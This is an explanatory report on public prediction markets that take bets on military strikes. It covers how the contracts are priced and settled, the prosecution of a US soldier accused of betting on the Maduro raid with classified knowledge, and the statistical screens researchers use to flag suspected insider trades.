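# Public betting markets on military action: leaked secrets, incentives and the risk of escalation

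## How a market on a military strike works and where such markets came from

A prediction market lets people buy and sell contracts on future events. Such markets have long covered sport and elections, and in 2026 they became a popular way to bet on war. Anyone with a crypto wallet could bet on whether the United States would strike Iran and by what date, whether the Iranian government would fall, and when a ceasefire would come.

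The dispute about these bets centers on whether people who know of a planned operation could reveal it by trading and moving a public price, whether officials and soldiers could be tempted to change events they have bet on, and whether a crisis could get worse if a government treats a jump in the odds as a warning and reacts to it. Reported cases already support the first concern. Axios' *War is the new get-rich-quick play on prediction markets* (2026) describes a new account that appeared to put in $30,000 hours before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and made more than $436,000. Similar reports followed the US-Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February. How serious each danger is depends a good deal on how the contracts work.

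### The contract and its price

An event contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Polymarket, a platform that runs on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), sells Yes and No shares in every question. One dollar, in a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, always buys one Yes share and one No share. Once the question is settled, the winning share is worth a dollar and the losing share is worth nothing.

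One week before 28 February 2026, a Yes share in the contract on a US strike on Iran by that date traded at 20 cents, according to *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026. A buyer of 1,000 shares paid $200. The strike came on the 28th, each share paid $1, and the buyer made $800. Without a strike, the buyer would have lost the $200. If the true chance of a strike is *p*, the average gain per share is *p* − 0.20 dollars, so the bet breaks even on average when *p* is 20%. People therefore read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance, called the implied probability.

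Shares trade until the market settles, so a trader can profit from a scare, even if no strike follows, by buying before the price rises and selling afterwards. The price can also fall. The day before the strike, this same contract had dropped to 7 cents, making the 1,000 shares worth $70. Someone who knew the strike was coming could then have paid 7 cents for each share that would pay out $1, as long as others were selling at that price.

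According to Polymarket's documentation, traders set these prices by posting offers to an order book, a list of all the open offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). If the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest ask is 40, the site displays the midpoint, 37 cents, as a 37% probability. The odds a newspaper quotes may therefore be a price at which nobody has traded. If the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead. A new market has no price until, say, one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. Because their offers add up to a dollar, the system creates one share of each kind and trading begins. Traders bet against each other rather than against a bookmaker, so whatever one wins on a strike, others lose.

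A price therefore shows what traders will pay, which does not prove that their collective forecast is accurate. Reading it as a probability assumes, as Fan and colleagues note, that traders are indifferent to risk and do not mind having their money tied up until the deadline. Either assumption may be false. Someone whose business would suffer in a war might pay 30 cents for a contract he thinks is worth 20, as insurance. Wealthy traders also influence the price more than poor ones. Polymarket sets no limit on the size of a trade, and when there are few other orders, a large one moves the price a long way whether or not the buyer knows anything. Measuring how well war prices forecast requires comparing them with what later happened.

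Trades on Polymarket are unusually public. An operator matches the offers on its own computers, and a program on the Polygon blockchain then completes the exchange and records its price, its size and the addresses of both wallets. Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can read this record and follow every account. They usually cannot tell who owns an account, because an address does not include a name and one person can trade from several wallets. On a stock exchange, the public sees only prices and quantities, but the regulator can find out who traded.

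### Many deadlines for one question

Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, each as a separate contract. Fan and colleagues call such a set a deadline ladder. The ladder "US strikes Iran by...?" had 63 deadlines between 11 January and 31 December 2026. Three of them, at their prices on 21 February, would have paid the buyer of 1,000 Yes shares as follows when the strike came a week later:

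| Deadline | Price of Yes | Cost of 1,000 shares | Profit after the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 20 cents | $200 | $800 |
| 31 March | 63 cents | $630 | $370 |
| 31 December | 75 cents | $750 | $250 |

A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so the price should never fall as the deadline moves later, and in practice it rarely does. Subtracting each price from the next gives the implied probability of a strike between the two deadlines, which was 20% for the last week of February, 43% for March and 12% for the rest of the year. The remaining 25% was the implied probability of no strike in 2026. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives about 0.27, the implied chance that a strike would come by the end of February if one came that year. The February contract's price was low because traders expected a strike after that month.

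The table also shows that a person with more precise secret knowledge could earn more. Somebody who knew only that Washington had decided to attack at some point in the year could make a third on his money with the December contract. Somebody who also knew the date, the kind of secret that armed forces guard most closely, could make four times his stake with the February contract, which has the nearest deadline.

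### Who decides that a strike happened

Every contract has written rules. The rules for one contract in the Iran series, which the blockchain data site Struct reproduces under *US strikes Iran by March 4, 2026*, required that bombs, drones or missiles launched by US forces hit Iranian ground or an Iranian embassy or consulate. Intercepted weapons did not count. The contract would therefore have paid as much for a single missile on a weapons depot as for a month of bombing. It would have paid nothing for a barrage that Iranian air defences stopped completely, though both governments would surely have regarded that as an attack.

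Users decide whether the event happened, a step called settlement. Under Polymarket's published procedure, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Other users then have two hours to object by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objection opens a second round, and another objection in that round sends the question to a vote by holders of UMA, a crypto token used to resolve such disputes. They debate for a day or two and vote for about two more, so a fully disputed contract takes four to six days to settle. Polymarket may publish clarifications of the rules during trading, but these may not change the basic intent of the question.

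UMA reports that only about 0.2% of requests reach a vote. Questions of war are more likely than most to do so, because the facts are murky and the governments involved have reasons to misrepresent them. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes a dispute that broke out in April 2026 over how to settle contracts on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, after more than $170 million had gone into them. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. One voter who admitted to ruling on his own bets told the newspaper that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest." In most disputes,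 the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

### Where people bet on war, and how much

Polymarket's main operators are based offshore, outside the direct reach of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts on American exchanges. Polymarket's chief rival, Kalshi, is a CFTC-registered exchange that files its rules with the agency and settles disputes itself. Polymarket hands disputes to outside token holders, and Chepkova notes that this also helped it to argue that it is a decentralised system beyond the CFTC's jurisdiction.

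In 2026, Polymarket offered contracts on strikes, an invasion and a ceasefire, and it opened more than a dozen new ones on the Iran conflict within days of the first strikes. Kalshi listed fewer Iran markets, and none of its ten busiest markets on the Monday after the strikes concerned geopolitics, according to Crypto News Australia's *War Wagers Surge as Conflict Betting Hits Record $2.4B and Scrutiny Mounts*. It did have a contract on when Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. If he died, the contract would settle at its last price before his death. When the strikes killed him, holders of Yes shares did not get the full dollar per share. Some sued, and Kalshi refunded fees and net losses. Polymarket's contracts on the same question paid in full. American law restricts war contracts on registered exchanges, and EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain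 Event Contracts* (2026) describes the review rule that the CFTC approved in December.

Polymarket users bet $425.4 million on geopolitical questions in the week that ended on 1 March 2026, up from $163.9 million the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026). That was about 18% of all betting on the site, and nine of the ten busiest geopolitical markets concerned Iran, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Geopolitics Bets Hit a Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026). The ladder of markets on a US strike alone had taken in $529 million since 22 December, according to a news story that the crypto exchange MEXC reposted. Trading continued after the first strikes. Armani (2026), in *How Polymarket Priced the 2026 Iran/Hormuz Crisis*, counted $190 million across 221 markets in 83 days on the crisis around the Strait of Hormuz,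 the sea lane that Iran declared closed. By the middle of May, people had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026).

These figures are trading volumes, which overstate the money at risk. A share is counted again each time it changes hands, and some tallies, including that of Fan and colleagues, value every share at one dollar even if the buyer paid seven cents. Some of the volume is also wash trading, in which one person, or a group acting together, buys and sells the same shares to make the market look busy. Fortune (2025), reporting on research at Columbia University, explained that such trades cost little because Polymarket charged no fees for a long time, and that they might later earn traders a token, which the founder had hinted at and which crypto companies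 often give to their most active users. The Columbia research classed nearly 25% of Polymarket's historical volume as wash trading. Fan and colleagues used the same method and flagged 13.8% of the shares in the markets they studied. Even after such a deduction, hundreds of millions of dollars changed hands over the war with Iran.

### Saddam Hussein and the Pentagon's market

People bet on war by deadline before blockchains existed. On 24 September 2002, TradeSports, a betting exchange based in Ireland, opened three contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer the leader of Iraq by the end of December, March or June. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz obtained the record of every trade up to 6 February 2003 for *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (2003). Between 2,500 and 3,000 people had traded by then, and trading in the three contracts totalled about $163,000, less than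 a three-thousandth of the amount traded on the Iran ladder in ten weeks.

Although the market was small, its June price closely tracked the "Saddameter", the odds of an invasion that the journalist William Saletan published in the online magazine *Slate* (the correlation was 0.88). Saletan did not know that the betting existed. A rise of ten percentage points in the price was associated with a rise of about a dollar in the price of a barrel of oil. This is evidence that the price followed the news, but it does not show that traders knew anything before it became public. Leigh and colleagues noted in a footnote that if policymakers began to act on market forecasts, the forecasts would no longer be independent of the policy, but they made light of the problem, writing "We should be so lucky." Others found the contracts distasteful. Zitzewitz answered, in the Las Vegas Sun's *Think Saddam Hussein's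 days are numbered?*, that war is terrible "but you'd like to have information about it."

From 2001 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, paid for the design of a Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would buy and sell futures on political developments in the Middle East. The firm Net Exchange developed it, with ideas from the economist Robin Hanson. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives examples of possible contracts, such as ones on how fast Egypt's non-oil economy would grow or whether the US military would withdraw from a certain country within two years. Traders could also have bet on combinations of events. Because few people would want the opposite side of any one combination, the designers planned a computerised market maker that would quote a price for each. They expected about 10,000 users.

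The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market never opened. On 28 July 2003 two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference to denounce it. They cited sample screens in the background of the project's website, which included in small type the assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden called the plan "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism." The Pentagon replied that markets gather scattered and even hidden information and often predict better than experts, but it cancelled the project within a day. John Poindexter, who headed the DARPA office responsible, offered his resignation by the end of the week.

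Hanson protested that the sample screens had misled people about the project, and he had a point, since its designers mainly intended it to forecast economic and political trends. Net Exchange announced a private version that would exclude assassinations and terrorist attacks. Commercial exchanges were less careful. Intrade offered contracts on the capture of Osama bin Laden and the bombing of Iran before it suspended all trading in March 2013.

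## Prosecutions and suspicious trades around secret operations

US prosecutors have charged one soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using military secrets to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro. His case is the first over insider trading on a prediction market to reach trial, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Other traders have made money betting on military operations, but no one has shown that they knew any secrets.

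### The soldier and the capture of Maduro

The secret was Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid in which US forces seized Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. Van Dyke, a 38-year-old master sergeant in the Army's Special Forces at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, helped plan the raid and took part in it, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*. On 8 December he received a security briefing and signed a promise never to reveal classified information "by writing, word, conduct, or otherwise." The CFTC quotes this agreement in its civil suit against him, *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

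Three days after he signed, Polymarket opened a contract that would pay if Maduro lost power by 31 January. People had already been betting on Maduro's fall for a year, through a contract with a deadline at the end of 2025.

The CFTC alleges that Van Dyke first tried to open an account at a US-regulated exchange that also offered contracts on Maduro. He applied on 24 December and contacted customer support on three different days, but never managed to open the account. On 26 December he moved about $35,000 from his bank to a cryptocurrency exchange account he had not used all year, and joined Polymarket. According to *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Skadden, he reached Polymarket's offshore site through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

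His failed application to a regulated American exchange could help him argue that he saw nothing wrong in the bet, since a man who meant to hide would probably not start there. But the Justice Department alleges that on 14 December, before he applied, he had created an email address under another name, which he later used to disguise his cryptocurrency account.

### What he bought, and at what price

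The CFTC lists his purchases of Yes shares in the January contract on Maduro, with times in US Eastern time:

| When | Yes shares bought |
|---|---|
| 30 December, evening | about 14,600 |
| 1 January, evening | 73,700 |
| 2 January, morning | about 90,300 |
| 2 January, 8:30 to 10 p.m. | more than 250,000 |

He paid $32,538 for just over 436,000 shares, or about 7.5 cents each (the CFTC gives 7.4). He bought more than half of them on the last evening, a few hours before the raid. The price implied roughly a one-in-thirteen chance that Maduro would be gone by the end of January. When the contract settled, he made a profit of more than $404,000.

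Van Dyke still took a risk, because the raid could have failed or commanders could have postponed it until February. But the price was so low that he could expect a profit without being sure the raid would succeed before the deadline. With an even chance, his shares would have been worth $218,000 on average, about $185,000 more than he paid.

His buying barely moved the price. A Yes share cost less than 13 cents from the morning of 29 December until 1:15 a.m. on 3 January, except for a momentary jump to about 22 cents at 10:42 p.m. on 2 January, after his last purchase. The CFTC does not identify who caused the jump. Anyone watching only the price would have had little warning of the raid. The public trading record showed a new wallet putting tens of thousands of dollars into a single unlikely event, but an observer could not have told from it whether the wallet's owner was a soldier or a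 reckless gambler.

The price had reached 37.5 cents by 4:21 a.m., when President Trump announced the capture, and it was 95.5 cents four minutes later. The rise before the announcement could have happened without insiders, because US missiles had already struck Caracas. If Van Dyke had bought his shares at 95.5 cents, he would have paid about $416,000 and made less than $20,000. Nearly all of his profit therefore came from buying before the attack became public.

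He also bet on whether US forces would be in Venezuela by 31 January, whether the United States would invade by then, and whether Trump would invoke war powers against the country. These bets earned a little over $5,000. The invasion contract settled as No, even though American troops had entered the capital and taken away the president. Van Dyke still made money on it because he sold his Yes shares on 3 January, before it settled. He also sold his war-powers shares that day, although that contract later paid out.

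The Justice Department reports about 13 bets and a profit of $409,881 across the four contracts. Its press release gives a total stake of $33,034 and dates the last bet to 26 January, but both details appear to be mistakes. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), citing the indictment, gives a stake of $33,934 and a last bet on 2 January, and Skadden gives the same stake. The 26 January date also makes little sense because the main contract had settled on 3 January and Van Dyke had withdrawn most of his winnings that day.

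*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, a 2026 analysis of informed trading, counts 11 Polymarket contracts connected with the raid, with about $89 million in total trading. Van Dyke's purchases were well under 1% of that sum.

### How investigators found him

Reports of unusual trading appeared in the press and on social media soon after the raid. The $436,000 that Axios reported matches the payout on Van Dyke's shares in the main contract before subtracting their cost. The Justice Department alleges that on 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed that he had lost access to its email address. The same day, he changed the email address on his cryptocurrency exchange account to the one he had created in December.

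Prosecutors say Van Dyke sent most of the money to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then to a new brokerage account. The CFTC alleges that on 15 January he converted $444,209 into dollars and moved it to his personal bank account. Polymarket has said it flagged his trading to the authorities and worked with investigators, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), an article produced with AI tools from other outlets' reports.

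The wallet was anonymous, but Van Dyke allegedly paid for his bets through a US cryptocurrency exchange where he had held an account since 2017, and funded that account from his own bank. Investigators could use those records to connect the wallet to him. PBS reports that the prosecution's evidence includes cryptocurrency exchange records, social media material, and the results of search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. A bettor who used less traceable money might be much harder to identify.

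The indictment also describes a photograph of Van Dyke in uniform with a rifle on the deck of a warship, taken hours after Maduro's capture, according to Michigan Public (2026). The picture supports the claim that he took part in the operation. The CFTC cites a screenshot that he uploaded to his Google account in November 2025, in which an AI system explained that the Special Forces keep many operational details secret. The agency uses it to show that he knew such information was not public, but this evidence is weaker because the answer was general and the quoted passages do not mention Venezuela.

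### The case in court

In April 2026 prosecutors charged Van Dyke with three violations of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures and related contracts, as well as wire fraud and an unlawful monetary transaction. Wire fraud carries the longest maximum sentence, 20 years. The CFTC sued him the same day and asked the court to make him give up his profits, pay a penalty and stop trading. Skadden notes that these were the first cases in which either the Justice Department or the CFTC alleged insider trading on a prediction market.

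Van Dyke was free on $250,000 bail. His lawyers asked Judge Margaret Garnett to dismiss the charges, arguing that the commodities law did not cover these bets and that government secrets were not "property" under wire fraud law (Bloomberg, 2026). The CFTC got permission to oppose the defense in the criminal case, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*. Garnett refused to dismiss the case but left the jury to decide whether the contracts were swaps, a type of financial contract that the commodities law covers.

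That decision could settle three of the five charges. If jurors decide that the contracts were ordinary bets, they could acquit him of the commodities offences without deciding whether he had secret information. The wire fraud and monetary transaction charges would remain.

Van Dyke's lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, but they have also suggested that whoever did could have relied on public information. "Our defense is that all of this information was out there," his lawyer Mark Geragos said at a hearing on 1 December. People were already speculating about Maduro's fall and US action in Venezuela through Polymarket's long-running contracts. But this speculation had left the price at about 7.5 cents, and it does not explain why the buyer put in most of his money on the last evening. That timing is stronger evidence against Van Dyke than the size of his profit, because a lucky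 gambler could have made the same profit per share by buying at a similar price days earlier.

Van Dyke's defence also concerns intent. Geragos argued that Van Dyke had not disclosed the operation or broken his nondisclosure agreements. Garnett ruled that his lawyers could not present compliance with those agreements as a defence to insider trading, but indicated that this could change if he testified. Van Dyke also plans to argue that people did not widely regard such trading by soldiers as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to limit that argument unless Van Dyke can show that he knew of other soldiers' bets when he placed his own and that they influenced his beliefs.

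The trial may reveal more about the people involved in the raid. Prosecutors plan to call members of Van Dyke's unit, who will probably wear disguises and testify under pseudonyms.

### Suspicions over strikes on Iran

Israel has also prosecuted people whom it accuses of using classified information to bet on strikes. The US-Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 raised similar suspicions about accounts whose owners the public could not identify. The day before the attack, a Yes share in the contract with a 28 February deadline cost about as little as Van Dyke had paid for each of his.

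CBS News reported in 2026 that suspected insider accounts had made $2.4 million on the war. Researchers have also pointed to six new accounts that made about $1.2 million, but they disagree on whether those accounts bet on the February attack or on a strike in October 2024. The $1.2 million is therefore poor evidence of a leak before the February attack, and adding it to the CBS figure could count some of the same profits twice.

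A large profit does not prove that a trader knew a secret. With so many deadlines and traders, some people would buy the right contract cheaply by chance, and others could have inferred an attack from public reports. A new account is somewhat more suspicious if it bets heavily on a single date just before a strike, but its owner may be an experienced trader using a new wallet. Van Dyke's prosecutors, by contrast, have evidence of his identity and his alleged role in the operation.

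Incomplete records can also make suspicious trades hard to investigate. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) examined a contract on Iran with a deadline of 30 April and a related contract on a ceasefire. The index of trades it used covered individual trades only from 8 to 11 April, when the contracts were being settled. For the first contract, the index held 3,995 trades worth $9.78 million, and one wallet accounted for 16% of that sum. Another 332 wallets traded in both contracts. Neither the size of these trades nor the overlap shows that anyone had inside information, because people who buy after the news is out don't need it. Earlier trades could have shown it, but the index did not contain them.

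## How suspected insiders are found in trading records

Polymarket's public record does not name traders, so researchers looking for insiders have to judge accounts by their behaviour, such as how much they bet, how close to the event they bet, and how often they won. Several groups published such searches between March and August 2026. One flagged more than 210,000 bets, and another flagged 152 wallets in military markets. The totals differ largely because the searches looked for different things. Nobody knows how many of the people behind these bets and wallets were insiders.

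### Size, timing and profit

Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. The two law professors, at Columbia University and the University of Haifa, scored each pairing of a wallet with a market, because a person may know a secret about one event and nothing about any other. A pairing scored higher if:

- the bet was large compared with other people's bets;
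- it was large compared with the same trader's usual bets;
- it made a profit;
- the trader placed it shortly before the event;
- the trader bet almost entirely on one side.

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairings. These bets won 69.9% of the time and earned, they estimate, $143 million in anomalous profit. To compare this win rate with chance, they ran a permutation test, which shuffles the data at random many times. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the shuffled results.

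Luck alone therefore does not explain these profits, but secrets are only one other possible explanation. The sample contained nearly 50,000 wallets, so each wallet was flagged in more than four markets on average, with a profit of about $680 per market. One secret can pay off in several contracts that cover the same event with different deadlines, but it is hard to believe that so many people had so many secrets. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen" and says he would also count as informed the traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election.

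Mitts and Ofir regard the $143 million as a lower bound because they ignored sales and positions under $500, and could not detect insiders who kept their bets small. But it could also overstate insiders' profits, since it includes gains by people who were good at forecasting.

Six new accounts made about $1.2 million betting on a strike on Iran. Mitts and Ofir date those bets to the hours before the attack of 28 February 2026. The other suggested date, October 2024, cannot be right if Nechepurenko (2026) is correct in *ForesightFlow* that total trading in the October 2024 market was only about $148,000, which is far less than the accounts' profit.

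### Skilled traders and one-time bettors

Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and his colleagues examined 1.72 million accounts, which had traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025, to find those that won more than luck would explain. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* describes their test. For each account, they kept the market, size, price and time of every trade, but chose at random whether the account had bought or sold. They did this 10,000 times and compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits. They reversed all of an account's trades on one event together, because a bet that Trump would win and a bet that Harris would lose are effectively the same bet.

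An account counted as a "skilled winner" if chance would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. By this test, 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, were skilled winners. That share proves little by itself, since up to 5% of accounts with no skill could pass by chance. Stronger evidence of skill is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another, while studies of mutual fund managers find that only about 10% repeat their success.

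Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, concludes that this informed minority is mostly responsible for making prices accurate. But these traders may not have secret information. Sports made up 42% of the markets, and a bettor who reads injury reports faster than others would pass the same test as one who reads classified cables.

The test also misses the kind of insider who matters most for military secrets, because it needs at least ten events to be reliable and a soldier with one secret may bet on only one. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*, the researcher Michelle Kendler-Kretsch describes new accounts that place conspicuous bets and then disappear, so that no single account keeps winning.

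Gomez-Cram and his colleagues therefore used a separate rule for one-time bettors. It flagged accounts that opened in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped trading once it was settled, and both staked and gained at least $1,000. This rule, not the skill test, produced the widely reported figure of 1,950 suspected insiders. Half of them made less than about $2,760, and together they made about $29 million. According to crypto.news, they moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than the skilled traders.

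Innocent people also behave this way. A newcomer may join during a war, win one bet and lose interest. An experienced trader may open a new account for every event to protect their privacy, and others open many accounts to collect promotional rewards. Because the rule requires a profit, it leaves out every newcomer who made the same kind of bet and lost.

The rule caught three accounts that bet on Maduro's fall and made a combined $626,484. One made $409,882, within a dollar of the profit that prosecutors attribute to Van Dyke. Another opened at 10:42 p.m. Eastern time on 2 January, the minute the price briefly jumped to about 22 cents, and went on to make $141,620. Its owner may have caused the jump, but the timing does not show what the owner knew. These matches also do not show how accurate the rule is, because Gomez-Cram and his colleagues had the Maduro case in mind when they introduced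 it.

### Cheap bets that win too often

In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi looked for successful bets at long odds. They counted a bet as a longshot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Across 435,672 settled markets they found 66,425 longshots, of which 14% won. The share was 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence matters, although the prices implied at most a 35% chance of winning.

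This is the most striking sign that some bettors know something that prices in military markets don't reflect. But these bets are not independent. When the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, the contracts for that Saturday, Sunday and Monday all paid out, so a single event made winners of 19 longshot bets. If traders in general underestimated the risk of war, a few surprise attacks could raise the win rate a good deal without any insiders. Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi point out that Trump's 2024 victory had the same effect on election bets.

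If the public had simply misjudged the odds, winning longshot bets should be spread among many bettors. One analysis instead found that some wallets won nearly all their longshots. These made up 18% of wallets in markets that a government, army or central bank decides, but only 11% in markets that voters decide, where insiders are unlikely. The difference suggests that something unusual is going on, but if 11% is normal without insiders, about 11 of every 18 near-perfect wallets in the first group would be expected anyway. A perfect record can also come from a single winning longshot bet.

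The other sign was that winning longshot bets usually outnumbered losing ones in the last twelve hours before military markets closed. However, Kendler-Kretsch and Szakonyi counted back from the moment Polymarket settled the market, and a strike settles it early. Any Yes bet placed just before an early settlement was bound to win, so part of the pattern comes from how they measured time.

One study of bets on the June 2025 strike considers whether bettors sold early as well as whether they won. Eight wallets made $1.8 million in profit, and four of them sold almost nothing as the price rose. Unsure bettors usually take some of their gains early, so holding until the end suggests confidence, although stubborn gamblers do it too.

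*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), a follow-up from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. Szakonyi and Michael Hornsby sorted 12,355 wallets that had placed longshots and called 556 of them "Orcas." An Orca bets on few markets and few topics and wins more than 75% of its longshots. The Collective reports that the Orca category includes most of the notorious cases from the press, as well as dozens of wallets that nobody had reported. The overlap with press cases is limited confirmation, because journalists had noticed those cases for much the same reason, which was that a few cheap bets had large payouts. The April brief's figure of $8 billion is the total trading in political markets with a high risk of insiders, not the amount suspected insiders staked.

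### What a 98% win rate proves

In May 2026, CBS News reported a claim by Bubblemaps, a company that analyses blockchain records, that suspected insiders had won 98% of their bets on the Iran war. Quartz (2026) reports that Bubblemaps believed nine accounts were connected and counted more than 80 bets and over $2.4 million in winnings. According to Coinlive, the company began with four new accounts that had each won about $400,000 on the contract for 28 February, then linked five others to them.

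Suppose 1,000 people with no inside information each buy a contract at 10 cents, and this is a fair price. About 100 of them will win. An investigator who studies only those 100 will find a win rate of 100%. If each of them had also bought contracts on the same event with later deadlines in March and April, the investigator could count 300 winning bets out of 300, although each person's three wins came from a single event.

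Bubblemaps chose its first four accounts because they had won, so their success is not evidence of anything beyond luck. Those four account for about two thirds of the $2.4 million. The other five are better evidence if Bubblemaps linked them by something unrelated to winning, such as a common source of money. The number of separate military operations the 80 bets covered matters more than the number of bets. Nicolas Vaiman, the company's founder, says luck alone cannot explain the figures, and he may be right. Nine connected accounts that bet almost only on American military operations are suspicious whatever their win rate.

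*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* has the same problem, since a high success rate is part of its definition of an Orca. Mitts and Ofir use profit as one of their five criteria, which raises the win rate of the bets they flag. To learn whether a type of bet predicts events, researchers have to choose the bets without looking at the results. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) did this for large trades by the first traders to move, and found that they were right 52.3% of the time, against a baseline of 50.2%. The gap is too consistent to be chance, but it is far smaller than the gap between 98% and 50%. The 52.3% figure covers all sorts of markets, so insiders could still do much better in the few that involve secrets.

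### How much leaked into the price

Maksym Nechepurenko, who works at a research company in Dubai, measures leaks by market instead of by account. His information leakage score is the share of a contract's total price change that took place before the news became public:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

The final value is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a contract opened at 20 cents, stood at 60 cents just before the news and then paid a dollar, the score is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.5. A score near 0 means almost all of the price movement came after the news. A negative score means the price moved away from the final value before the news.

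For a contract with a deadline, such as "US strikes Iran by 28 February?", Nechepurenko uses the price one minute before the public could observe the event. This version works only if the event happened, because otherwise there is no moment to measure from. It also needs a correction for time. A contract on a strike within 30 days loses value on every quiet day, since fewer days remain. If it opened at 20 cents and the daily risk stayed the same, its fair price with three days left would be about 2 cents. Suppose a strike came at that point, when the price was 7 cents. The uncorrected score would be (0.07 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or −0.16, even though 7 cents was more than the passage of time would justify. The corrected score replaces the opening price in the first bracket with the expected price:

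corrected score = (price just before the event − expected price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

Here it would be (0.07 − 0.02) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.06.

The score for the attack of 28 February depends heavily on where the measurement starts. The contract cost 20 cents a week before the attack, 7 cents the day before and, according to Mitts and Ofir, 17 cents when one of the suspected insiders began to buy, 71 minutes before the news. The score is about −0.04 over the week, which suggests no leak, and about 0.11 over the last day. Six new accounts made $1.2 million. The score measures how far traders moved the price, and insiders can make a lot of money without moving it far if enough people are willing to sell to them.

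Very few markets can be scored reliably. Nechepurenko requires the opening price to be between 10 and 90 cents, because a contract that opens at 94 cents and rises to 99.6 would otherwise score 0.93 for a trivial change. This rule also excludes contracts that open below 10 cents, where trading on a secret is most profitable. The final value must differ from the opening price by at least 5 cents, and the score must stay roughly the same when he shifts the time of the event slightly.

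*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 contracts on military, corporate and regulatory events. It could calculate a leakage score for 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores were stable. Of 32 contracts from well-known cases of suspected insider trading, it could score only one, on the approval of a bitcoin fund. That contract's score was 0.012, which indicates almost no leak.

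The wording of the contracts was the biggest obstacle. Fourteen of the 32 depended on words such as "strike" or "custody," which make it hard to say exactly when the event happened. Even where the wording was clearer, the dates were unreliable. Nechepurenko had an AI model search the web for them, but a second check of 50 contracts agreed on the exact date only 57.8% of the time, below the 90% he wanted. Agreement was higher, at 78.9%, for military and corporate events.

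Using the wrong date can change the sign of a score, as an earlier calculation by Nechepurenko shows. For a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April, he got 0.11 when he used the date of a rescue mission on 3 April, and −0.33 when he used the hour before settlement. The contract's price had fallen to almost nothing after the mission because most traders thought a rescue did not count as entering Iran, but it settled as Yes. People who bought it cheaply could have won by reading the rules better, yet a search for successful longshots might have flagged them.

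### How many flagged accounts belong to insiders

Even an accurate screen can flag mostly innocent people if insiders are rare. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an insider, and that a screen flags 90% of insiders and 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, the results would be:

| | Insiders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |

The screen flags 10,890 accounts, and only 900 of them, about 8%, belong to insiders. If insiders were ten times as common, the share would rise to about 48%. This is a good reason to search military markets separately from sports markets, where far more of the bettors have no secrets to use.

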